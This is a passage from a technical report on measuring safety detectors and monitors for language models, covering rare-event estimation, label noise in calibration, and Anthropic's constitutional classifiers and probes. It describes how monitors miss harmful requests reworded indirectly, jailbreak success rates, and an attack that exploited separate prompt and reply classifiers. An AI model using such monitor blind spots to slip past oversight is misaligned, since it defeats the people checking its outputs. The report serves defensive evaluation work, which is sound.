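Wei and colleagues wanted the estimated share of missed comments to be within 20% of the true share with 95% probability, which meant a recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. By the usual formula, random sampling needs about 2,250 labels for this at their 4.1% miss rate, but about 960,000 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Even half that many would be impractical. They also found that adding strata didn't help at lower rates, because each stratum then had too few pilot labels to estimate how much its outputs varied.

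A poor scoring model makes stratified estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, provided people label the samples. If the scores come from the detector being evaluated, its worst misses will be hard to find because their low scores place them in the largest stratum. A second detector may score them higher, unless it has the same weaknesses.

Importance sampling gives every output its own chance of selection and weights each label by the inverse of that chance. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) traces its use for testing classifiers to Sawade and colleagues, and the use of score-based strata to Bennett and Carvalho. An unsafe output that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection counts as 10,000 unsafe outputs, so finding just one can change the estimate drastically. The 2012 paper instead fits a statistical model to the scores of each class, which needs very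 few labels. This method relies on an assumed shape for each score distribution, and there are almost no labels to check that shape in the range where the missed unsafe outputs lie.

### Inferring the base rate from the flag rate

An operator who knows a detector's error rates can estimate the base rate without labelling any current traffic. The flag rate is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where π is the base rate. Solving for π gives

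π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. With 80% recall, a 1% false positive rate and a flag rate of 1.0079%, it gives 0.0079/79, or 1 in 10,000.

The numerator is the difference between the flag rate and the false positive rate, which are nearly equal, so a small error in either one causes a large error in the estimate. If the operator believes the false positive rate is 0.9%, the same flag rate implies a base rate of 0.14%, 14 times too high. If the operator believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. Even with 100,000 labelled safe outputs, the operator would measure a 1% false positive rate with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, four times the size of the numerator.

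Measuring the base rate this way with a standard error of 20% would take about 40 million labelled safe outputs, whereas random labelling achieves the same precision with 250,000 labels. Unlabelled traffic can't replace the safe outputs, because it contains the unsafe outputs that the operator is trying to count. The formula works well when the base rate is several percent, but for rare unsafe outputs it is worse than counting them directly.

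### Producing rare outputs on purpose

A different approach is to make a model generate unsafe outputs more often and then correct the estimate for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing that checking one reply per prompt can miss rare harmful replies. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small and medium-sized models and drew 10,000 replies per request from each model. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

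Some of the increase could be due to errors by the automated judge that decided which replies were harmful. A judge that mislabels 1 safe reply in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests whose replies were all safe. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of requests. Its error rate must therefore have been lower than 1 in 10,000 on Olmo's replies, though not necessarily on Llama's.

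To avoid drawing 10,000 replies each time, Angell and colleagues sample from a "proposal", a version of the model that they steer towards harmful replies by adding a vector to its internal activations. Each harmful reply y then counts only as much as its probability under the original model, p(y), relative to its probability under the proposal, q(y):

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If half the proposal's replies are harmful and the average weight on those is 1/5,000, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. They report matching the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and estimating probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500.

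Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for what makes a proposal good. The estimate's variance, relative to the square of the true probability, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of the proposal's outputs that show the event, and χ² measures how far its mix of such outputs differs from the original model's. With r = 50%, a perfect mix and 500 outputs, the standard error is 4.5% of the true value.

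The second term poses the greater risk. Suppose half of a model's unsafe outputs are of a kind that the proposal almost never produces. Most estimates will then be about half the true value, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. Very occasionally, one of these outputs will be sampled with a very large weight and push the estimate far too high.

Their method, iterative unalignment, trains the proposal by changing the model's weights:

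1. Generate a batch of outputs from the current proposal.
2. Adjust the weights to raise a substitute score that tends to rise with the event, such as the average log-probability of a target word.
3. Penalise the proposal for departing from the original model's next-token probabilities.
4. Strengthen the penalty if the weights p/q become too uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.
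5. After 300 such rounds, freeze the proposal, generate fresh outputs and apply the formula above.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular token or a high score from a profanity classifier, and the outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long. For the token events, they could calculate reliable reference values down to about one in a billion from the models' next-token probabilities.

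For the rarest tokens, with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 outputs for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. It was still about 950 times more efficient after accounting for training the proposal. Across all 80 single-token tests with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the median efficiency gain was 5,670-fold.

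Training takes the same amount of computation however common the event is, so the saving disappears for more common events. These results are for three chosen words appearing in a set order in ten tokens of GPT-2 output, with the same factor-of-ten target.

| Probability of the event | Outputs needed, plain sampling | Outputs needed, trained proposal | Gain in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017× |
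| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42× |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6× |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |

At a rate of about 1 in 10,000, the method used more than twice as much compute as plain sampling. It could still be worthwhile if people have to label the final outputs, because they would label 256 instead of 29,000, though an automated judge would have to check the outputs generated during training. A factor of ten is also a loose target. Real harms have no existing substitute score, and a score that favours one kind of harm would lead the proposal to neglect the others. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training by sampling only from the original model and shifting effort towards partial outputs that look likely to become harmful.

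All these methods estimate how often a model misbehaves on given prompts. An operator could also use them to estimate the detector's recall by dividing the total weight of the unsafe outputs it flags by that of all the unsafe outputs. The estimate would apply only to those prompts, and the operator would still need to know how often users send similar ones.

### Test examples that don't resemble real cases

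Most published recall figures are measured on unsafe examples that researchers wrote, generated with a model or collected from red teams (people who try to provoke harmful behaviour). Recall on such a set is an average over the kinds of example it contains, and real misuse may have a different mix. A larger test set of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but does not correct for any difference in the mix.

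*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows how much wording alone can matter. The study tests monitors that read requests, so it applies to output detectors only by analogy. Karne had a language model rewrite 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Two human annotators checked 100 of these sets of three. One judged that the intent stayed the same in 97% of them, and the other in 100%.

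Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect, while 298 were direct and 335 blunt. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions, 77% of the direct ones and 94% of the blunt ones. Weighted by the benchmarks' own mix, the average is 84%, but indirect requests barely affect it because there are so few of them. A model wrote nearly all the indirect versions, so the 15% is based mostly on synthetic examples, and nobody knows how many real users phrase harmful requests that way.

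### Recall on requests the model answers

Karne mainly asked whether monitors catch the requests that the protected model would answer, since catching a request it would refuse anyway adds little. Gemma-4-31B replied eight times to each version, and a request counted as answered if an automated judge found that at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 indirect versions but only 71 direct and 12 blunt ones. Requests counted as refused may still be answered occasionally, since a request that gets a harmful reply 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting one in eight tries.

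Karne then set each of seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from the WildChat collection. The table shows each monitor's recall on the indirect versions. The last column shows how many misses each monitor had among 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

| Monitor | Recall, refused | Recall, answered | Ratio | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
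| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The interval for the smallest ratio starts at 1.0, so that monitor may catch refused and answered indirect requests equally often, though its ratio on direct requests was 2.0. With a second target model, Qwen3-32B, the ratios for the four text-reading monitors were lower, between 1.0 and 3.4.

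The refused and answered groups contain different requests, so the gap could partly reflect milder requests that both the model and the monitors let through. As evidence against this, Karne reports that the ratio, pooled over the text-reading monitors, stayed above 1 in all eight harm categories. Two independent graders also judged Gemma's answers against the original wording and rated them harmful for 86% of the 344 requests.

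The monitors also tended to miss the same requests. Combining two monitors, so that a request was flagged if either one flagged it, never beat the best single monitor within the same 1% budget. Shared misses are also a problem for stratified labelling, because a second detector can't move the first one's misses into a smaller stratum if it also scores them low.

Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of other harmful requests, which raised its recall on held-out answered requests from 24% to 98%. However, it then flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data reduced that to 1.1%, but recall fell to 89%.

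A detector that reads outputs avoids part of the problem, because a refused request produces no unsafe output to catch. But the problem returns if its test examples come from another model, or from a model with its safety training removed, since those outputs may be more blatant than anything the deployed model would write. A better test set would come from sampling the deployed model many times per prompt and keeping the unsafe replies.

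Karne also found that thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from the LMSYS-Chat collection. Karne had removed the conversations marked as toxic, but an operator who put those flag rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula, with a 1% false positive rate and 80% recall, would conclude that 1.3% to 3.3% of the prompts were unsafe.

Resetting the thresholds to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat solved the false-alarm problem but lowered recall sharply. Qwen3Guard missed 330 of the 344 requests, up from 245, and all the other monitors also missed more.

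## Which guarantees survive noisy labels?

Recall in the last section was calculated as if every test example labelled unsafe were unsafe, and the thresholds before that were set as if every calibration output were safe. Real safety data contain both kinds of error. Neither kind normally pushes the false positive rate more than trivially above the budget, so the false-alarm guarantee still roughly holds, but measured recall is no longer reliable. The false-alarm guarantee fails most often when people go too far in removing the errors or correcting for them.

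As before, a is the share of examples labelled unsafe that are really safe (noisy positives), and b is the share of examples labelled safe that are really unsafe (hidden positives).

### Recall measured on noisy positives

Noisy positives play no part in setting the threshold, which depends only on safe calibration outputs. They may have made the detector worse during training, but the order-statistic rule holds regardless of the detector's quality.

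They do distort a test of recall. If the mislabelled positives are random safe outputs, the detector flags them at its false positive rate f. Solving the earlier identity for true recall gives

true recall = (measured recall − a·f) / (1 − a).

With a = 20% and f = 0.1%, a measured recall of 56% means a true recall of 70%. A perfect detector would measure only about 80%, so an operator who required a measured recall of 90% on this test set would reject every detector.

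The corrected value rises with a, so an operator who knows only a range for a can get bounds by substituting its two endpoints. The table does this for a measured recall of 56%. Its last column drops the assumption that the errors are random and allows the detector to flag anything from none to all of the mislabelled positives.

| What the operator knows about a | True recall, random errors | True recall, any errors |
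|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20% | 70% | 45% to 70% |
| Between 10% and 30% | 62% to 80% | 37% to 80% |
| Nothing | 56% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

Random label errors can only lower measured recall, so the measured figure is a lower bound on true recall. Clustered errors can also raise it. In the section on training, 20% of the outputs labeled unsafe belonged to one harmless type, and the detector that flagged this type had a true recall of 50% but a measured recall of 60%. The correction raises the measured figure to 75%, increasing the overstatement from 10 points to 25.

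Reviewers can quickly reveal the problem by labelling a few of the positives that the detector flagged. If the errors are random, almost none of these are safe. If the detector flags every mislabelled positive, 20 of every 56 are safe, and a sample of ten has a 99% chance of containing at least one safe output.

Measuring recall only on positives that reviewers have confirmed is often simpler than correcting for label noise. If reviewers check a random 200 labeled positives and find that 40 are safe, and the detector flags 112 of the other 160, estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 77%. This estimate is valid even if the label errors cluster. Using the same 200 labels only to estimate a, the share of labeled positives that are actually safe, would give a range of 15% to 26% for a and therefore 66% to 76% for recall. The second recall range is narrower, but it omits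 the sampling error in the measured recall and depends on label errors being random.

### Hidden positives make the threshold too strict

Hidden positives in the calibration set take up part of the false-alarm budget, because a good detector gives them high scores. The operator controls the measured rate, which by the earlier formula is

measured FPR = (1 − b)·FPR + b·TPR.

Suppose the false-positive budget α is 0.1% and hidden positives make up b = 0.05% of the examples labeled negative. At 80% recall, flagging the hidden positives uses 0.04 points of the budget, which leaves 0.06 points for real false positives. When b exceeds α, recall can't exceed α/b. With b = 0.2%, that limit is 50%, even for a detector that separates the two classes perfectly.

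The next table applies the formula to detector A, the hypothetical detector with recall f^0.05, at a 0.1% budget and with unlimited calibration data.

| Hidden positives among calibration outputs (b) | True FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100% | 71% |
| 0.01% | 0.093% | 71% |
| 0.05% | 0.065% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 0.033% | 67% |
| 0.2% | Under 0.001% | 50% |
| 1% | Practically 0 | 10% |

If an operator calibrates on unlabelled traffic, b is the base rate of unsafe outputs. The loss is negligible at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 but severe at 1 in 500, where a smaller budget would make it worse.

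Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a version of this result for finite samples. Their setting is the detection of outliers, such as fraudulent payments, with a reference set that contains a few unnoticed ones. They use the rule that bounds the average false positive rate. If the calibration set holds n₀ safe outputs and n₁ hidden positives, the chance of flagging a new safe output is at most

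α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)]·(R − α),

where R is the expected share of the hidden positives that score above the threshold. The rate therefore stays within budget as long as the detector flags hidden positives more often than the budget allows it to flag safe outputs. Bashari and colleagues consider this the usual case, and found the false positive rate too low, not too high, on nine datasets.

The condition can fail in safety data if the detector itself, or a similar model, chose the "safe" labels, because the hidden positives are then the unsafe outputs that the detector scores low. But even if the detector flags none of them, the formula's bound rises only from α to about α(1 + n₁/n₀). A 0.1% budget becomes 0.1002% with b = 0.2%, and 0.105% with b = 5%.

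### Cleaning can remove the wrong examples

Hidden positives leave part of the false-positive budget unused, but deleting every calibration output that looks suspicious can push the false positive rate above its target. The simplest version of this approach, which Bashari and colleagues call Naive-Trim, removes the m highest-scoring outputs, where m is a guess at the number of hidden positives. Some of those outputs are safe, and they are the safe outputs most likely to cause false alarms. On one public dataset with 5% outliers, Naive-Trim's false positive rate was well above the target.

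Suppose 50 of 100,000 calibration outputs are hidden positives, and the operator removes the 200 highest-scoring outputs. If 40 of those are unsafe, the other 160 are safe. A 0.1% budget then allows about 100 more flags among the remaining outputs. About 260 safe outputs therefore score above the threshold, so the true false positive rate is about 0.26%.

Filtering the calibration set with a second detector can do more damage. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of safe outputs, and these are the ones the first detector scores highest, the first detector's true false positive rate becomes 1.1% instead of 0.1%. If the two detectors make unrelated errors, the rate stays near 0.1%. The filtered calibration set can't show which case applies, because it no longer contains the removed outputs.

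This is also the only way noisy positives can harm the false-alarm guarantee. If a judge model sorts traffic into "safe" and "unsafe", every safe output it labels "unsafe" is missing from the calibration set. In the earlier example, the judge always mislabelled one harmless type that makes up 0.05% of safe traffic. A detector that flags that type would have a true false-positive rate of about 0.15% at a 0.1% budget. The guarantee therefore survives noisy positives only if the calibration set is a random sample of safe traffic rather than a set filtered by a judge.

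Bashari and colleagues' method, Label-Trim, also selects the highest-scoring outputs in the calibration set, but people label them before any are removed. It removes only the confirmed outliers and keeps the safe outputs. This resembles the earlier recommendation for recent traffic, which was to read down from the highest score until enough safe outputs turn up, except that Label-Trim fixes the number of labels in advance.

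A few labels can make a large difference when the false-positive budget is small. Suppose 20 of 10,000 calibration outputs are hidden positives, and the budget is 0.1% with 95% confidence. The order-statistic rule puts the threshold at the fifth-highest score. Without cleaning, only four calibration outputs score above it, so the detector catches at most 4 of the 20 hidden positives. If 16 of the 20 score above the fifth-highest safe output, reviewers who read the top 21 outputs will find those 16 and five safe ones. Moving the threshold to the fifth-highest safe score then raises recall on the hidden positives from at most 20% to 80%. Bashari and colleagues, who work with label budgets of around 50, report that the gain in their experiments was largest when the target rate was low and there were few outliers, as in this example.

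However, the reviewers must not remove safe outputs by mistake, because each such removal moves the threshold down by one place. In this example, three of these mistakes would raise the risk of exceeding the false-positive budget from 3% to 22%. If the labels run out before the reviewers find every hidden positive, those that remain only keep the threshold stricter than necessary.

### Correcting the threshold for known noise rates

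An operator can also leave the calibration set alone and subtract the effect of the hidden positives. In their 2021 paper on label noise, Yao and colleagues give an algorithm that does this without any correctly labelled data. It uses the fact that the measured and true false positive rates differ by

D = b/(1 − a − b) × (measured recall − measured FPR).

Everything on the right except a and b comes from the noisy data. The algorithm has five steps:

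1. Split the examples labelled safe into three parts and those labelled unsafe into two.
2. Train a detector on one part of each.
3. Score the second safe part. Each score is a candidate threshold, and the order-statistic rule gives an upper limit on the measured false positive rate there.
4. Use the remaining part of each class to estimate D at every candidate, replacing any negative estimate with zero.
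5. Subtract D from the upper limit, and choose the lowest threshold at which the result is within the budget.

If a = 20%, b = 0.05%, recall is 80% and the false-positive budget is 0.1%, then D is 0.04 percentage points, so the measured limit may rise to 0.14%.

Yao and colleagues prove that the risk of exceeding the budget is at most δ plus terms that vanish as the samples grow. The proof needs four assumptions. Mislabelled examples must be random draws from the other class, with a + b below 1. The safe part that supplies the thresholds must be large enough for the order-statistic rule. At every threshold, the trained detector must flag a larger share of the examples labelled unsafe than of those labelled safe. The density of the scores must be bounded above and below, which excludes a detector that gives many outputs the same round score. The theorem also includes a small safety margin.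 The experiments set it to zero, but a margin of 0.0001 gave nearly identical results.

In one of their examples, ignoring label noise cuts recall from 64% to 30%. Safe scores follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unsafe scores one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 15% of the examples in each labelled class belong to the other. At a 5% false positive budget, the correct threshold is 1.64. Ignoring the noise raises it to 2.52, even with unlimited data, which lowers the true false positive rate to 0.6%.

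When a and b are unknown, the operator can enter lower bounds for them instead. Entering zero for both gives the ordinary order-statistic rule. The table shows simulations with three-dimensional normal data in which 5% of the examples in each labelled class were mislabelled. The budget was 10%, with a 10% accepted risk of exceeding it, and there were 2,000 training examples per class.

| Noise rates given to the algorithm | Thresholds over budget | Average recall |
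|---|---|---|
| Zero (ordinary rule) | 0% | 73% |
| 3% and 3%, too low | 0.5% | 77% |
| 5% and 5%, exact | 8.7% | 80% |
| 7% and 7%, too high | 46.2% | 83% |

Overstating the noise rates breaks the guarantee, and more data makes the problem worse. With 200 examples per class instead of 2,000, the overstated rates put 13.6% of thresholds over budget. Even unbiased estimates don't preserve the guarantee, because they are too high about half the time. When Yao and colleagues drew the noise rates at random around the true values, about 20% of thresholds exceeded the budget at every sample size, twice the accepted risk. With an existing estimator, the failure rate reached 96% in one setting.

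The algorithm also worked on 4,601 emails with artificially corrupted labels. When it was given the exact noise rates, between 8.0% and 9.6% of its thresholds exceeded the budget, within the accepted 10%. Recall was 3 to 9 points higher than with the ordinary rule, depending on the classifier. Two training methods designed to resist label noise did much worse in the simulations. One exceeded the budget in more than 60% of runs at every sample size, and the other in 99% of runs on the smallest samples. This is expected, since neither method takes a false-alarm budget as an input, but it shows that noise-tolerant training alone doesn't produce a valid threshold.

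All of these tests used budgets of 5% or 10%. At a 0.1% budget, the correction is much less reliable because an error in b changes the true false positive rate by almost the same amount. If b is 0.05% and the operator believes it is 0.1%, the true rate rises to 0.14%. Estimating b with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points when its value is 0.05% would take about 50,000 random labels.

An audit of practical size can give a lower bound on b, but the bound recovers little. If a random audit of 10,000 outputs labelled safe finds five hidden positives, the 95% lower bound on b is 0.02%, which recovers at most 0.016 of the 0.04 points. Reading the highest-scoring outputs takes far fewer labels and doesn't require knowing b. The correction makes more sense for budgets of several percent, or where privacy rules stop reviewers from reading the texts.

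### When the data reveal the noise rates

Estimating the noise rates a and b from the noisy data alone would avoid the audit, but different rates can produce identical data (see the section on training), and recall depends on which rates are correct. Suppose 20% of the outputs labelled unsafe look exactly like ordinary safe outputs. A detector that flags only the other 80% has a recall of 100% if those 20% are labelling errors, and 80% if they are really unsafe.

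*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) shows that, for any noisy dataset, exactly one pair of true class distributions meets two conditions, even when the classes overlap and the two noise rates are unknown and unequal. The first condition is that a + b is below 1. The second, called mutual irreducibility, is that the distribution of unsafe outputs can't be described as a mixture of the safe distribution and something else, or vice versa. Blanchard and colleagues call this solution maximal denoising because it attributes as much of the overlap as possible to wrong labels.

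Their method estimates the largest share of one distribution that another could contain. An operator can roughly estimate this from the detector's own scores. If 40% of the outputs labelled safe fall below some low score, but only 8% of the positives do, then random safe outputs can make up at most 8/40, or 20%, of the positives. At the top of the ranking, if a threshold flags 60% of the positives and 0.05% of the outputs labelled safe, then b is at most 0.05/60, or about 0.08%. Maximal denoising takes the tightest such limit over all possible regions as the true value. The tightest limits tend to come from regions with few examples, so they are also the noisiest.

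For a safety detector, mutual irreducibility is an optimistic assumption. If some unsafe outputs look like ordinary replies, such as a correct but dangerous answer in the tone of a chemistry lesson, the method counts them as labelling errors and drops them from the recall calculation. It then gives upper bounds on the noise, but Yao and colleagues' algorithm requires lower bounds.

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method also handles more than two classes. They make the more specific assumption that a logistic regression on known features would give the correct probability of each true class. The probability that a text is unsafe then approaches 0 at one extreme and 1 at the other, so if even the most blatant texts are labelled unsafe only 90% of the time, the other 10% must be labelling errors. The features must not be redundant, and the labelling errors must again be random within each true class.

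The method treats the true labels as missing data and alternates between two steps. It first computes how likely each example is to belong to each true class, given its features and noisy label. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the class shares, the noise rates and the regression. The fit never worsens between rounds, but the method may settle on a local optimum, so Zhang and colleagues recommend several starting points.

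They repeated some of Yao and colleagues' simulations. These are the averages for normal data with 5% noise in each class, a 5% budget and 5,000 examples per class.

| Method | Average FPR | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, noise ignored | 1.7% | 54% |
| Yao and colleagues, lower bounds | 1.6% | 53% |
| Yao and colleagues, exact noise rates | 3.9% | 68% |
| Zhang and colleagues, noise rates estimated | 5.0% | 72% |

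The second row probably understates what lower bounds can do. The formula Zhang and colleagues print for those bounds, if taken literally, sets both noise rates to zero, which would turn the correction off. The results are almost identical to those of the ordinary rule, which is consistent with the correction being off.

The last row also has a weakness, because when the average false positive rate equals the budget, many individual thresholds exceed it. The proven guarantee is that the false positive rate is at most α plus an error proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 examples and the unstated constant set to 1, that error is one percentage point, ten times a 0.1% budget. In two further simulations with a 5% budget, the data didn't fit the logistic assumption. The average rate stayed close to 5% in one, but in the other it was about 6% and barely fell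 with more data. Zhang and colleagues say that combining their estimates with the order-statistic approach restores the stricter guarantee, but Yao and colleagues' result for unbiased estimates is a reason to test that claim before relying on it.

Ignoring label noise made the threshold too strict with two classes, but with more classes it can also break an error limit. This matters for detectors that have several harm categories with a separate limit for each. In an experiment on satellite images of six types of land, with a 10% limit on one type's error rate, a method that ignored the noise exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 percentage points once the noise level reached 10%. Zhang and colleagues' method did not exceed it by more than 0.1 points at any noise level they tried.

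### Choosing which alarms to review

Most of these remedies depend on people reading outputs. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that ranks a monitor's alarms by how likely each one is to be false, to decide which ones people should read first. Its "positive" class is therefore the safe one, the reverse of the usage elsewhere in this report.

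The study covers four combinations of monitor and dataset, in which the monitors evaluate records of what language-model agents did. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were on safe records. Sorting alarms by the monitor's score didn't separate the false ones from the genuine ones, because both occurred at every score level.

For each combination, the method gets 40 verified safe records that raised no alarm and a set of unlabelled alarms. This is a biased sample of safe behaviour, because the monitor accepted those 40 records and rejected the ones that the method has to find. Treating all alarms as unsafe during training would teach it to repeat the monitor's mistakes. Yan and colleagues respond in three ways:

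- They shift the representation of the known safe records towards the boundary between alarm and no alarm, and reduce the training penalty on alarms that look as if they might be false.
- They train several ranking models and teach a single model to reproduce the order on which those models agree.
- They adjust the final order using similarities between alarms and the support that each one gets from related safe records.

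The test set had 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. The table shows how many of the first alarms in each order were false, averaged over three training runs for the trained methods. PULDA has the highest average precision of the existing methods.

| Order of review | First 27 alarms (5%) | First 104 alarms (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, expected | 12.7 | 48.7 |
| Monitor's own score | 12.0 | 50.0 |
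| Language-model judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA | 17.0 | 53.3 |
| Yan and colleagues | 22.7 | 65.0 |

On a larger set of 4,054 alarms from another benchmark, Yan and colleagues' method found 94 false alarms in the first 5%, compared with 66 for PULDA. Only about 46% of its top-ranked alarms were false, compared with 84% in the smaller test. In both tests, an operator who dismissed the top-ranked alarms unread would discard genuine ones. Yan and colleagues say that a high rank doesn't certify an alarm as safe, and their method leaves the monitor's decisions unchanged.

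The benefit also depends on the mix of alarms. About half the alarms in the main test were false, but more than 99% would be false at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 1% false positive rate. False alarms would then be easy to find, so reviewers would want to start from the other end of the list, where genuine alarms should be more common. The study doesn't report how well the ranking finds genuine alarms.

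False alarms that reviewers confirm could serve as training examples of difficult safe behaviour. They shouldn't go into a calibration set, because they all come from safe traffic that the monitor already flags. Adding them would make high scores look more common among safe outputs than they are, and the threshold would end up too high.

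## What have detectors for language models achieved, and at what rate of false alarms?

In December 2025, Anthropic tested a new detector on traffic to one of its Claude models, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. People Anthropic paid to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. In June 2026, Anthropic released a more capable model with detectors so broad that they blocked almost every question about biology. Its reports on the two systems give how often the detectors flag traffic, but not how much real misuse the detectors miss.

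Outside research suggests that detectors could often miss unfamiliar forms of misbehaviour. In one test at a 1% false positive rate, a detector caught 91% of unsafe conversations that resembled its training data, but only about 31% of unsafe conversations of seven kinds that were absent from that data.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced Anthropic's method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They generated synthetic examples of allowed and prohibited text from the company's written rules, which they call a constitution. They then varied the examples and added large pools of harmless text to limit false alarms. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the reply as the model wrote it. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

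According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also raised compute costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million queries.

### Reusing the protected model's computation

To reduce the compute cost, Cunningham and colleagues tested detectors in 2025 that reuse the protected model's own activations. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The detectors read only prompts, not replies. There were four designs:

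- The mean probe averages the activations over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompt and scores the average.
- The moving-average probe scores each token and keeps a running average, in which the newest token has half the weight. The prompt's score is the highest value this average reaches.
- The suffix probe adds a question about whether the prompt seeks dangerous biological information, then reads the activations at the end of that question.
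- The retrained-layer classifier shares most of the protected model's computation but has its own version of the last layer or layers.

The mean probe does badly on long prompts. If 20 of 2,000 tokens are dangerous, their scores get only 1% of the weight in the average. With the moving average, three consecutive tokens that each score 1 raise the value from 0 to 0.875, however long the prompt is.

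Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by log-scaled AUROC, using separate classifiers of different sizes as a baseline. The mean probe did worse than a classifier that uses 0.6% as much compute as the protected model. The other two probes scored between classifiers that use 2% and 9%. A single retrained layer, which uses about 4%, slightly outperformed a separate classifier that uses 25%, and retraining more layers gave no clear improvement. The compute figures for the probes and retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

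About 2,500 of the roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts came from people who had attacked earlier Claude models. Those attackers had no access to the new detectors and didn't know how they worked, so the results are weak evidence of how a probe would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

The study also tested cascades. If the first stage costs C₁ per prompt, the second costs C₂, and the first passes on a share f of harmless prompts, the average cost is

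C₁ + f·C₂.

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the protected model and sends 5% of cases (f = 5%) to a second stage that uses as much compute as that model, the total is 5.1% of the protected model's compute. The best cascades reduce compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

Some cascades outperformed the strong classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happens because the two stages make different mistakes. With a low enough first threshold, the weak stage removes many prompts that the strong one would wrongly flag and few that it would rightly flag. But an attack that the weak stage misses never reaches the strong one, so a cascade that does well on a fixed test set may do worse against deliberate attacks.

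### How a probe learns to score an unfinished reply

Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the use of separate classifiers for prompts and replies, because some replies look harmless without the prompt. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with its prompt. It used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers, which made a probe that needs little compute more attractive.

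A probe that runs while the model is writing must score an exchange before it is finished, but the training label covers the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin identically, and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the probe to give the shared opening a 50% probability of harm, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to avoid this. The loss for one exchange takes four steps:

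1. Compute a logit at each token from the activations of every layer. A logit of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, and higher values mean a higher probability.
2. Average each logit with those of the 15 tokens before it. Call the result z.
3. Compute the cross-entropy between each z and the label of the whole exchange.
4. Take a weighted average of these losses, in which each position's weight is proportional to exp(z/τ). Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

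The smoothing in step 2 stops a single odd token from triggering a flag. If one token in a 16-token window has a logit of 30 and the other 15 have logits of −4, the average is about −1.9, which still counts as harmless. Smoothing delays detection slightly. If the logits switch from −4 to 4, the average takes eight tokens to reach 0. A window of about 16 tokens worked best. In use, the probe keeps an exponential moving average instead, which requires storing only one number.

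The softmax weighting in step 4 concentrates the loss on the positions where the probe's logits for harm are highest. The table gives the loss for an exchange with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 2.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.72 | 2.12 |
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |

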